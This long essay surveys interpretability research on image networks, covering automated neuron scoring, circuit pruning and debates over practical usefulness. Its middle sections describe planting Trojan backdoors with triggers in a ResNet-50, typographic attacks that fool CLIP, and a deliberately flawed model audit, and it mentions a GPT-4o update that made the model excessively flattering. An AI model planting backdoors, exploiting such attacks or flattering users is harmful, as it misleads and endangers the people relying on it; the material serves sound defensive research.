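If neither photograph resembles one set more than the other photograph does, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%. If $\alpha$ times the bracket is 2, $p$ is 88%. The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such pairs. The researchers fitted only $\alpha$, using 5% of the neurons that people had already rated.

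The score correlated with the human results at 0.80 for single neurons, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 that the noisy human data would allow. The researchers then tested its predictions on new neurons. In both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and ran the human test on them with 236 people. People did best on the high-scoring neurons and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen neurons in between. This is much better evidence than the original correlation, because the predictions were made before the human results were collected.

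Zimmermann and colleagues automatically scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 image models, which they estimated would have cost over a billion dollars with human subjects. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. InceptionV1, the network on which the circuits team did most of its work, scored highest, though not by a wide margin. This supports the note in the team's own code that the network's neurons are unusually meaningful.

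Network Dissection had ranked the same network below ResNet and VGG by counting how many different concepts appeared in the last convolutional layer. That count partly reflects the layer's width. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of that layer in AlexNet, it matched many more concepts. An average over all neurons does not grow with width in this way.

Like the human test, the score also focuses on the most extreme images, and it is higher when images look alike. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance because its neurons happened to respond to colours. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first of 100 rounds of training, then fell for the remaining rounds while accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple colour and shape detectors and later replaces them with ones that are harder to read. Across all the models, scores rose with depth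 through most of the network before dropping near the end. This fits badly with the circuits team's remarks on InceptionV1's deeper layers, perhaps because matching pictures is easier than naming what they share.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automatically measures how clear a neuron's theme is, whether the neuron has several themes, and how much it duplicates other neurons. The paper compares these measures with human ratings in user studies.

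### Pruning a network down to one answer

Labels and scores describe neurons one at a time, but finding a circuit means deciding which connections matter. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) credits Hamblin and colleagues with automating this for image networks in 2022 by pruning, or removing connections until only the needed ones remain.

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extended that work to all 1,000 output categories of AlexNet. For each category they gave every connection $w$ a score,

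$$S_w=\frac1n\sum_{x} a_w(x)\,\frac{\partial z(x)}{\partial a_w(x)},$$

where $a_w(x)$ is the signal that the connection carries for photograph $x$ and $z(x)$ is the category's output. If a connection carries a signal of 2 and each unit of signal adds 3 to the output, it contributes about 6. Four photographs per category were enough to put the connections in a stable order. The program then removed connections from the lowest score upwards, and stopped when the remaining circuit could no longer do its job well enough.

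To test each circuit, Andrade and Konkle ran the full network but took the category's output from the circuit. They scored it by how often the network correctly identified photographs of that category, minus how often it assigned that category to other photographs. The circuits, with an average of 45.3% of their connections removed, averaged 47.5% across categories on new photographs, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network.

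That result makes the circuits look faithful, but it is of limited help to someone who wants to understand the network. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so a typical circuit would still contain some 33 million, over 600 times as many as the curve circuit. The two averages also give little information about whether the network and the circuit get the same photographs right. The network is right on 52.3% of photographs and the circuit on 47.5%, which add up to less than 100%, so in principle they could be right on entirely different ones. That is very unlikely here, but only a comparison photograph by photograph would rule it out.

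In a related study, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, the same group (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) found much smaller circuits. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's performance on their measure. As they pruned, performance often rose before it fell. At its peak, the median circuit reached 188% of the baseline with 13.3% of the connections.

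An explanation of a network should reproduce its mistakes as well as its successes, especially for anyone looking for faults. A circuit that is more accurate than the network it came from is therefore not a better explanation of that network. Suppose the network recognises 50 of 100 photographs of a category and the circuit recognises 94. The circuit is right on at least 44 photographs that the network gets wrong, so it leaves out whatever causes those mistakes.

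Andrade and colleagues suspect that the full network uses inhibition to resolve competition between pathways. The pruning procedure would tend to remove this inhibition. A connection that lowers the category's output gets a negative score and is among the first removed. A connection that keeps a neuron silent can score zero, because a small change in the signal to a silent neuron doesn't affect the output, even though removing the connection entirely might let the neuron fire. In the curve circuit, negative weights of this kind cancelled the echoes from curves facing the wrong way.

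The measure of performance can also overstate how well a circuit works. In the first study, Andrade and Konkle adjusted one constant per circuit to get the best result, which can make a category's output exceed the others more often. In an invented example, this raises the share of a category's photographs that the network recognises from 45% to 88%, and the share of other photographs that it wrongly assigns to that category from 0.05% to 3%. The difference between the two shares rises from about 45 points to 85, which is 189% of the baseline. In a test with 20 photographs from each of 1,000 categories, that means about 9 more right answers and nearly 600 more false ones. A score should therefore compare the circuit's output with the network's own output on every photograph.

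Another common approach decides which connections to remove by testing them instead of estimating their effects. ACDC (2023) replaces the signal on each connection in turn with the signal from a different input, and drops the connection if the output hardly changes. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports that ACDC rediscovered circuits that researchers had already found by hand in language models, and that Rajaram and colleagues extended circuit discovery to vision. They showed that editing the extracted parts could change a model's predictions and make it more robust. ACDC's results can depend on the order of testing, because if two connections do the same job, neither seems necessary while the other is present, and the program drops whichever it reaches first.

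Recent work has concentrated on making these circuits more specific and more reliable. Rajaram and colleagues' method builds one circuit from a few example images, which merges everything the examples have in common. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) looks for a separate circuit for each concept that the model represents in an image, including concepts unrelated to the image's category. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) treats a vision transformer as a graph and selects the connections that are sufficient for a given classification. For each photograph, it makes a version without the object that looks as natural as possible, because a crude alteration such as a grey square could change the model's behaviour for unrelated reasons. It then checks the circuit by using it to steer the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) provides guarantees that a circuit is stable, which addresses the worry that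 different examples would have produced a different circuit.

### Did the critics cause the turn to automation?

Some automated methods predate the vision circuit work that critics target. In 2017, three years before the Circuits thread began, Bau and colleagues wrote that visualisations reduce a network to "images which themselves must be interpreted", and that they wanted to match neurons to concepts directly. MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and Hamblin's pruning method also existed by 2023, when Casper wrote in posts that automation was the only hope for this kind of analysis.

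The circuits work itself seems to have influenced automated labelling more than its critics did. Oikarinen and Weng cited the OpenAI team's articles among manual studies that give high-quality explanations but take great effort. MILAN's developers wrote that visualisation could not support large-scale analysis. They also cited *Curve Circuits* as evidence that networks contain features, such as orientation, that earlier labelling programs could not name, and presented MILAN as the first automatic method that could. The OpenAI system of 2023 came partly from the circuits team, since Cammarata and Goh were among its ten authors. The team had spent months on ten neurons and already knew that this was slow.

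Papers on finding circuits give similar reasons. *Granular Concept Circuits* describes manual analysis as impractical for large models, and *EXP-CAM* describes early circuit studies as limited by manual inspection. Casper and Hendrycks and Hiscott made the same complaint about scale, but Olah had already called scale the main downside of circuits in 2021. The critics may still have had an effect, since authors do not always name everyone who influenced them.

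Scepticism has most clearly affected scoring. The machine interpretability score copies the forced-choice test that the Tübingen group devised to measure whether feature visualizations help people, and it uses that group's human data. Zimmermann and colleagues said they automated the test because of cost, and that earlier human evaluations had been limited, slow and partly inconclusive. They cited, among others, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of sparse autoencoders in a small language model, in which a person rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Blind rating guards against researchers seeing what they hope to see, but a person still has to spend time on every feature.

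## Benchmarks and practical trials

Whether the complaint about usefulness is fair depends on what people have built, found or fixed by looking inside image networks, and on whether a method that took less work would have done as well.

### What the vision team got out of its own work

The team studying curve detectors wrote a prototype after learning that aerial imaging, self-driving cars and medical research all need software that finds curves in pictures. Given a photograph, the program calculated which earlier neurons had made the curve detectors fire and turned their contributions into a drawing. The drawing showed lines and curves clearly, but it also had many stray strokes at right angles to them, because short perpendicular lines also excite curve detectors.

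A second version fitted smooth mathematical curves instead of drawing pixels. The team ran many photographs of butterflies through the network, picked out the neurons that responded to butterflies in general, and combined them with the curve fitting. The program then produced equations for a butterfly's outline, although nobody had written rules for recognising butterflies. The team did not compare it in detail with existing software, and expected classical algorithms tuned for the job to do better. They presented the prototype as an example of how people might reuse parts of a trained network.

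One of the team's practical findings was that CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, can mistake an apple for an iPod if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described this weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, after studying CLIP with much the same tools that the team had used on InceptionV1. The attack exploits the model's late neurons, which respond to written words as well as to pictures.

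OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a finance neuron that fires for both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. If the model relies on this neuron to recognise piggy banks, dollar signs printed over a photograph of a dog should push its answer towards "piggy bank". They had this effect when tested.

To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers printed a piece of text at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if the model's first choice became the category they were aiming for. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these results:

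| Target category | Printed text | How the team found the text | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | Looking through neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | Trying category names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | Looking through neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | Dollar signs | Looking through neurons | 36.4% |

It is less clear how much of this was predicted from the neurons. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that it was using text to classify images. The "iPod" attack came from a search through the short names of ImageNet categories, which requires no knowledge of neurons.

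A fair test would have included a second group who knew only that CLIP can read and had to suggest words. They would surely have thought of "trash" for a waste container. Dollar signs for a piggy bank are less obvious, but that attack was the least successful of the four. The errors also depend on the captions CLIP chooses between, and better-worded captions greatly reduce them. Even so, this is the best example of the team's methods revealing a fault that ordinary testing would probably have missed, since few test photographs have the wrong name written on them.

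The CLIP study also found associations that could cause harm in a product. One neuron links the Middle East with terrorism, and another fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The team also looked for the terrorism link beyond single neurons by comparing the model's responses to pictures of written words. The response to "terrorist" was closer to the response to "Muslims" than to that for any other word that did not contain "terror". OpenAI hoped that tools for this kind of analysis would help people anticipate such problems, but expected the associations to persist even after further training for a particular use.

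In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, soon after the CLIP study appeared, Olah said there were no compelling examples yet of anyone using this kind of understanding to improve a model. He partly welcomed that. Someone worried about AI might feel this way because, as *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* explains, the better people understand a model, the easier it is to make it more powerful. But the complaint that circuit analysis lacks practical use also covers finding and fixing faults, and this argument gives no reason to welcome slow progress there.

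### What Casper asked for

Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, lists three things that people should be able to do with an interpretability tool:

1. Prediction: say how a network will handle interesting inputs that nobody has tried.
2. Control: change what a network does by editing its weights.
3. Replacement: swap a network for a simpler program, or recover the rule that its makers used to train it.

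In each case he wanted to know whether the tool could compete with other ways of doing the job. The handwritten curve detectors come closest to replacement, but they replaced only one part of a network. Deleting 13 text neurons in the MILAN work came closer to control, and it raised a classifier's accuracy by a few points.

Casper listed useful results of kinds that researchers had already obtained without mechanistic interpretability, such as taking apart an image generator to control its pictures, switching off neurons responsible for biases, describing in words the kinds of input on which networks fail, and finding Trojans. He asked readers to imagine hearing that mechanistic interpretability had produced them, because he wanted every method held to the same standard. His list shows that useful results were achievable, but it is also selective. He picked the successes of a much larger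 field, so the list doesn't show that a typical paper in that field was more useful.

### Finding planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark around the demand for prediction. They planted Trojans in a ResNet-50 because looking for a Trojan is like looking for an unknown fault, except that the experimenters know the right answer.

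To plant them, they altered a small share of the ImageNet photographs or their labels, about one in 3,000 for most of the Trojans, and trained the network for two more passes over the data. Its accuracy on normal photographs fell by 2.9 points. The twelve Trojans were of three kinds:

- Four respond to a small patch pasted into the photograph. A smiley face turns 95.8% of photographs into "bullfrog".
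- Four respond to the style of the whole picture. A photograph redrawn with the texture of elephant skin becomes "ice cream" every time.
- Four respond to an ordinary object. A photograph that happens to contain a fork becomes "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

In the first experiment, Casper and colleagues tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. They gave the tools photographs that already contained the trigger patch and measured how well the highlighted area matched it. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

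In the main experiment, the tools had to produce pictures of the trigger without receiving any image that contained it. Casper and colleagues tested nine methods. For each method, 100 people looked at ten of its pictures per Trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Correcting for guessing as in the Tübingen experiments gives a recognition rate of about 42%.

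Four of the nine methods were versions of feature visualization. Two of these made pictures of the output neuron for the category that the Trojan produces, such as "cicada". The other two made pictures of ten neurons in the previous layer, which Casper and colleagues chose by doubling each neuron's activity and keeping those that raised the category's score the most. These two methods come closest in the benchmark to explaining an answer through the neurons behind it, but they worked less well than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across several neurons, and that pictures of single neurons mostly show features unrelated to the trigger.

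The results also depended on how the picture was made. The versions based on the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* failed. A version that generates the picture with a small neural network, from a 2018 *Distill* article that Olah co-wrote, was among the four best methods when applied to the output neuron. The benchmark is therefore evidence against some of the vision team's tools and in favour of another.

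The other three of the best four came from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. Casper had helped develop one of these methods earlier, and the other two were new in this study, so it would be reasonable to want someone else to repeat the comparison. None of the methods traced a circuit through the weights, so the benchmark provides little evidence about what a person could find by doing that. Casper and colleagues doubted that failure on the benchmark would be strong evidence against a tool. But networks tend to learn Trojans as especially strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find than Trojans.

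### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest with two tasks, open to any method. The first was to beat the 49% record, which Yun's group did. The second was to identify four more Trojans with secret triggers in the same network. A spoon triggered the label "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag".

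| Entry | Method | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Searches pieces of real photographs for ones that fool the network | 1 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Feature visualization with weaker constraints on the picture | 3 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Generates a trigger, describes it with CLIP and redraws it with an image generator | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | Measures how strongly the network's answer responds to concepts named in words | 4 of 4 |
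| Yun and colleagues | Trains an image generator to make patches that fool the network | 4 of 4 |

Tagade and Rumbelow's method builds directly on the vision team's. They optimised an image for the output neuron, as in 2017, but found that maximising the neuron's activity tended to hide the Trojan among the category's normal features. They therefore changed the objective so that the image had to match a direction instead. The method found three of the four planted faults, a respectable practical result for feature visualization.

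Nicolson's method uses directions in a layer's activations but no single neurons. He trained a layer of weights that converts CLIP's representation of a word into the activations $a$ of the network under test. This gives a direction $v_c$ for any concept $c$, such as "spoon". With $z_k$ for the network's score for category $k$, the sensitivity of that category to the concept is

$$S_{c,k}=v_c\cdot\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a}.$$

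A large positive value means that the score for "lawn mower" rises when the activations shift towards "spoon". To avoid listing concepts that any network would associate with lawn mowers, such as grass, Nicolson ranked the concepts by how much more sensitive the tampered network was to each one than a normal network was.

Yun and colleagues also compared the tampered network with a clean one. Someone checking whether a supplier has altered a known model could do the same, but an engineer looking for an ordinary fault has no fault-free copy of the network. The two entries that found all four triggers may therefore work less well on natural faults than their results suggest.

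Together, the original study and the competition produced several methods that helped people find all the patch and object Trojans. Casper and colleagues saw this as encouraging evidence that modern tools may be practical for this kind of fault. The style Trojans remained very hard to find.

### Reverse-engineering a network on request

Casper had complained that researchers choose tasks that suit their methods, so in February 2023 he set one himself. He invented a rule that sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting labels. The network agreed with the rule on 95.58% of test images. To win, someone had to recover the rule from the network and explain how the network applied it. Casper gave a few hints, including a picture of a handwritten 1.

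Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, describe how they solved the challenge, starting at a hackathon. The network's last hidden layer has 200 neurons. When they plotted the layer's activity along the two directions in which it varied most, the images formed a V, with one group at the point and the other spread along both arms.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then made a feature visualization of every neuron in the layer. Many showed a 1, and many others showed its negative, with light and dark reversed. Casper's clue picture lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the direction of the other. The two concluded that the network measures how much an image resembles the clue. Images very similar to it or very different from it go into one group, and those in between go into the other. Their formula agreed with the network on 96.2%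 of images.

Casper's rule had used the distance between an image $x$ and the clue $c$, meaning the sum of the differences between their pixels. The formula that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found multiplies each pixel of the image by the clue's pixel minus one half, and adds up the results. These look different but are nearly the same. With brightness running from 0 to 1, and if every pixel of the clue is either 0 or 1,

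$$\sum_i |x_i-c_i|=\sum_i c_i-2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i-\tfrac12\right).$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every image, so the distance falls by two whenever their score rises by one. Most pixels in these digit images are close to black or white, so the two rules sort the images almost identically.

The solvers also tested their account of the neurons, in which 48 detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and the other 121 do nothing. Setting the detectors to zero gave confusing results, because the detectors for the negative have values below zero when they detect nothing. When the solvers set each neuron to its lowest value instead, the results matched their predictions. Switching off the detectors for the negative reduced performance to chance on images that resembled the negative, and hardly affected performance on images that resembled the 1. Switching off the detectors for the 1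 had the opposite effect. In a causal scrubbing test, 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. It is also the clearest case of the vision team's techniques helping to solve a problem set by someone else, since the solvers named feature visualization as one of their two most useful tools. Several people had got stuck on the challenges, which Casper had expected to go unsolved for longer.

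The clue weakened the test because it allowed one person to find the rule by trying things on the model, with no mechanistic analysis. Casper regretted giving it, though he was confident that the winners would have succeeded without it. The network was also tiny and its rule was built around a single picture, so success is weak evidence that the approach would work on a large network.

Casper's second challenge was a small transformer that sorted pairs of whole numbers into two groups. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network works but did not recover the labeling rule. They argued that nobody could, because the network had instead learned to give each pair the same label as nearby pairs. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". He also concluded that if networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning a neat program, researchers who look for neat programs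 will make little progress on larger networks.

Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a later puzzle from the trading firm that avoids the problem with Casper's clue. Entrants received every weight of a network that outputs 0 for almost any input, so they could learn little by testing inputs and had to work from the weights. The firm was initially unsure anyone could solve it. It set the puzzle partly because its own researchers sometimes face the same situation when interpreting features of complex models, which suggests some demand for these skills outside AI safety.

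### Should an explanation have to be useful?

The second challenge shows how far apart the two sides are on standards. Casper's stated goal was to recover the rule, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn failed to do so. But if the aim is to make true statements about a network, they succeeded completely, because they correctly found that the network does not contain the rule.

Olah defended circuit analysis by arguing that it should be judged on whether its claims are true. He told 80,000 Hours that people can understand small pieces of a network objectively, but that starting with them would make it a struggle to build up to large networks and make the analysis really useful.

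He also had in mind a different use, which he called microscope AI, where people would study a network to learn what it has learned about the world. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* contains a small example. A feature visualization of a neuron for South Africa included the word "Imbewu", which the team had never seen and found to be the name of a South African television drama. The researchers called this charming but did not claim it was a deep insight.

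Olah and Jermyn argue that early metrics can mislead a young field. Any single score discards most of the data behind it. Their standard illustration is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same averages, spread and correlation but look completely different when plotted. They say that scientists in a mature field have narrowed the possibilities to a few hypotheses and can choose a measurement that distinguishes between them. Interpretability researchers have not narrowed the possibilities this way. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy could have tested every available theory carefully and still been wrong, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics.

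Olah and Jermyn accept the use of numbers but expect measurement to follow from observation, just as scientists discovered cells long before doctors began counting white blood cells. They also suggest that researchers are drawn to summary numbers partly because a result in a familiar format looks like science and is therefore easy to defend.

The Trojan benchmark partly supports these critiques. The record of 49% is an average over twelve Trojans. If people did no better than guessing on the four style Trojans, their average on the other eight would have been about 67%, so the same figure could describe a tool that is fairly good at one job and useless for another. The two ways of making feature visualizations also got very different results. Anyone who had benchmarked only the 2017 version would have wrongly concluded that feature visualization cannot reveal Trojans.

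But people learned this by running a benchmark. Olah and his co-authors had published both ways of making the pictures by 2018, and people could not have learned from true statements about curve detectors which was better at exposing a hidden fault. An auditor with a week to check a network needs to know which tool will help them find more faults in that time, and it doesn't help much to know that each tool produces some true statements.

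Olah and Jermyn's argument touches on another difficulty with benchmarks. If experimenters train a network in the normal way, they don't know the correct explanation and can't mark a tool's answers. If they plant a mechanism in the network, they can mark the answers but don't know whether that mechanism resembles those that normal training produces. Such a benchmark is best read as a basic check. Passing it is a reason for confidence in a tool, particularly on a task that someone else chose, and failing it is a reason to investigate further.

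The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper accepted exploratory work as long as it did not take up most of the field's effort, and he asked researchers who do it to explain how it could plausibly lead to practical value. For the curve study, that depends on whether people can extend the method to harder features and larger networks.

### What has happened since 2025

The best-known practical setback came in March 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Google DeepMind's researchers announced they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users wrote.

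This result comes from language models, but it matters for the vision work because sparse autoencoders are the main tool for separating the features mixed together in InceptionV1's neurons. However, people looking for harmful intent know in advance what they want to find. Sparse autoencoders should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with a hidden trigger, and DeepMind's result does not settle that case. The 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues is somewhat closer to it, since the agents did not know in advance which internal features mattered, and the tools gave no advantage there either.

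Amodei describes a more encouraging trial in his 2025 essay. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The trial resembles the Trojan benchmark, except that the teams could also use other methods. Their success therefore shows that the tools can help, but not how much they helped.

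The top-down approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, representation engineering, lets researchers find patterns of activity and also strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks and Hiscott say they have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and to remove knowledge that could help people do harm. Such results would meet Casper's demand for control, but they owe little to the analysis of single neurons or weights. Because the people reporting the results also promote the method, independent comparisons would be useful.

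Potts thinks it unfair to say that interpretability has led to no improvements. He gives several examples, which differ in how closely they are related to the vision circuits:

- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way of showing what parts of an image a network responds to, and used it to find a classifier that was the best of its time on ImageNet. This is vision work, but it came seven years before the Circuits thread.
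- Researchers improved vision transformers after studying odd internal behaviour and adding extra "register" tokens, which are inputs that carry no part of the image. This too is vision work, but it did not come from tracing circuits between neurons.
- The discovery of induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a repeated phrase, led to better designs for a rival type of network called the state space model. Olah's group at Anthropic had described induction heads after it moved from vision to language.

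Of these, the induction heads have the strongest link to the vision work. The same researchers carried over the aim of reading mechanisms from weights, and others then used their findings to design better networks. This is a real but indirect engineering gain, and it concerns capability. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn as interpretability. Under so broad a definition, we would expect the field to have contributed something, so its contributions are weak evidence that circuit analysis is useful.

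He is much less positive about safety, where he says he still has no success story. His example is a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit that caused it.

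Goodfire, which develops and sells interpretability tools, concedes in *On optimism for interpretability* that nobody can really understand, edit or debug a neural network yet in the way programmers expect to with ordinary software. It presents this as a reason to invest in the tools.

Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk before its release, he would rely on large, varied teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability. He expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them, and he would want other methods ready by then.
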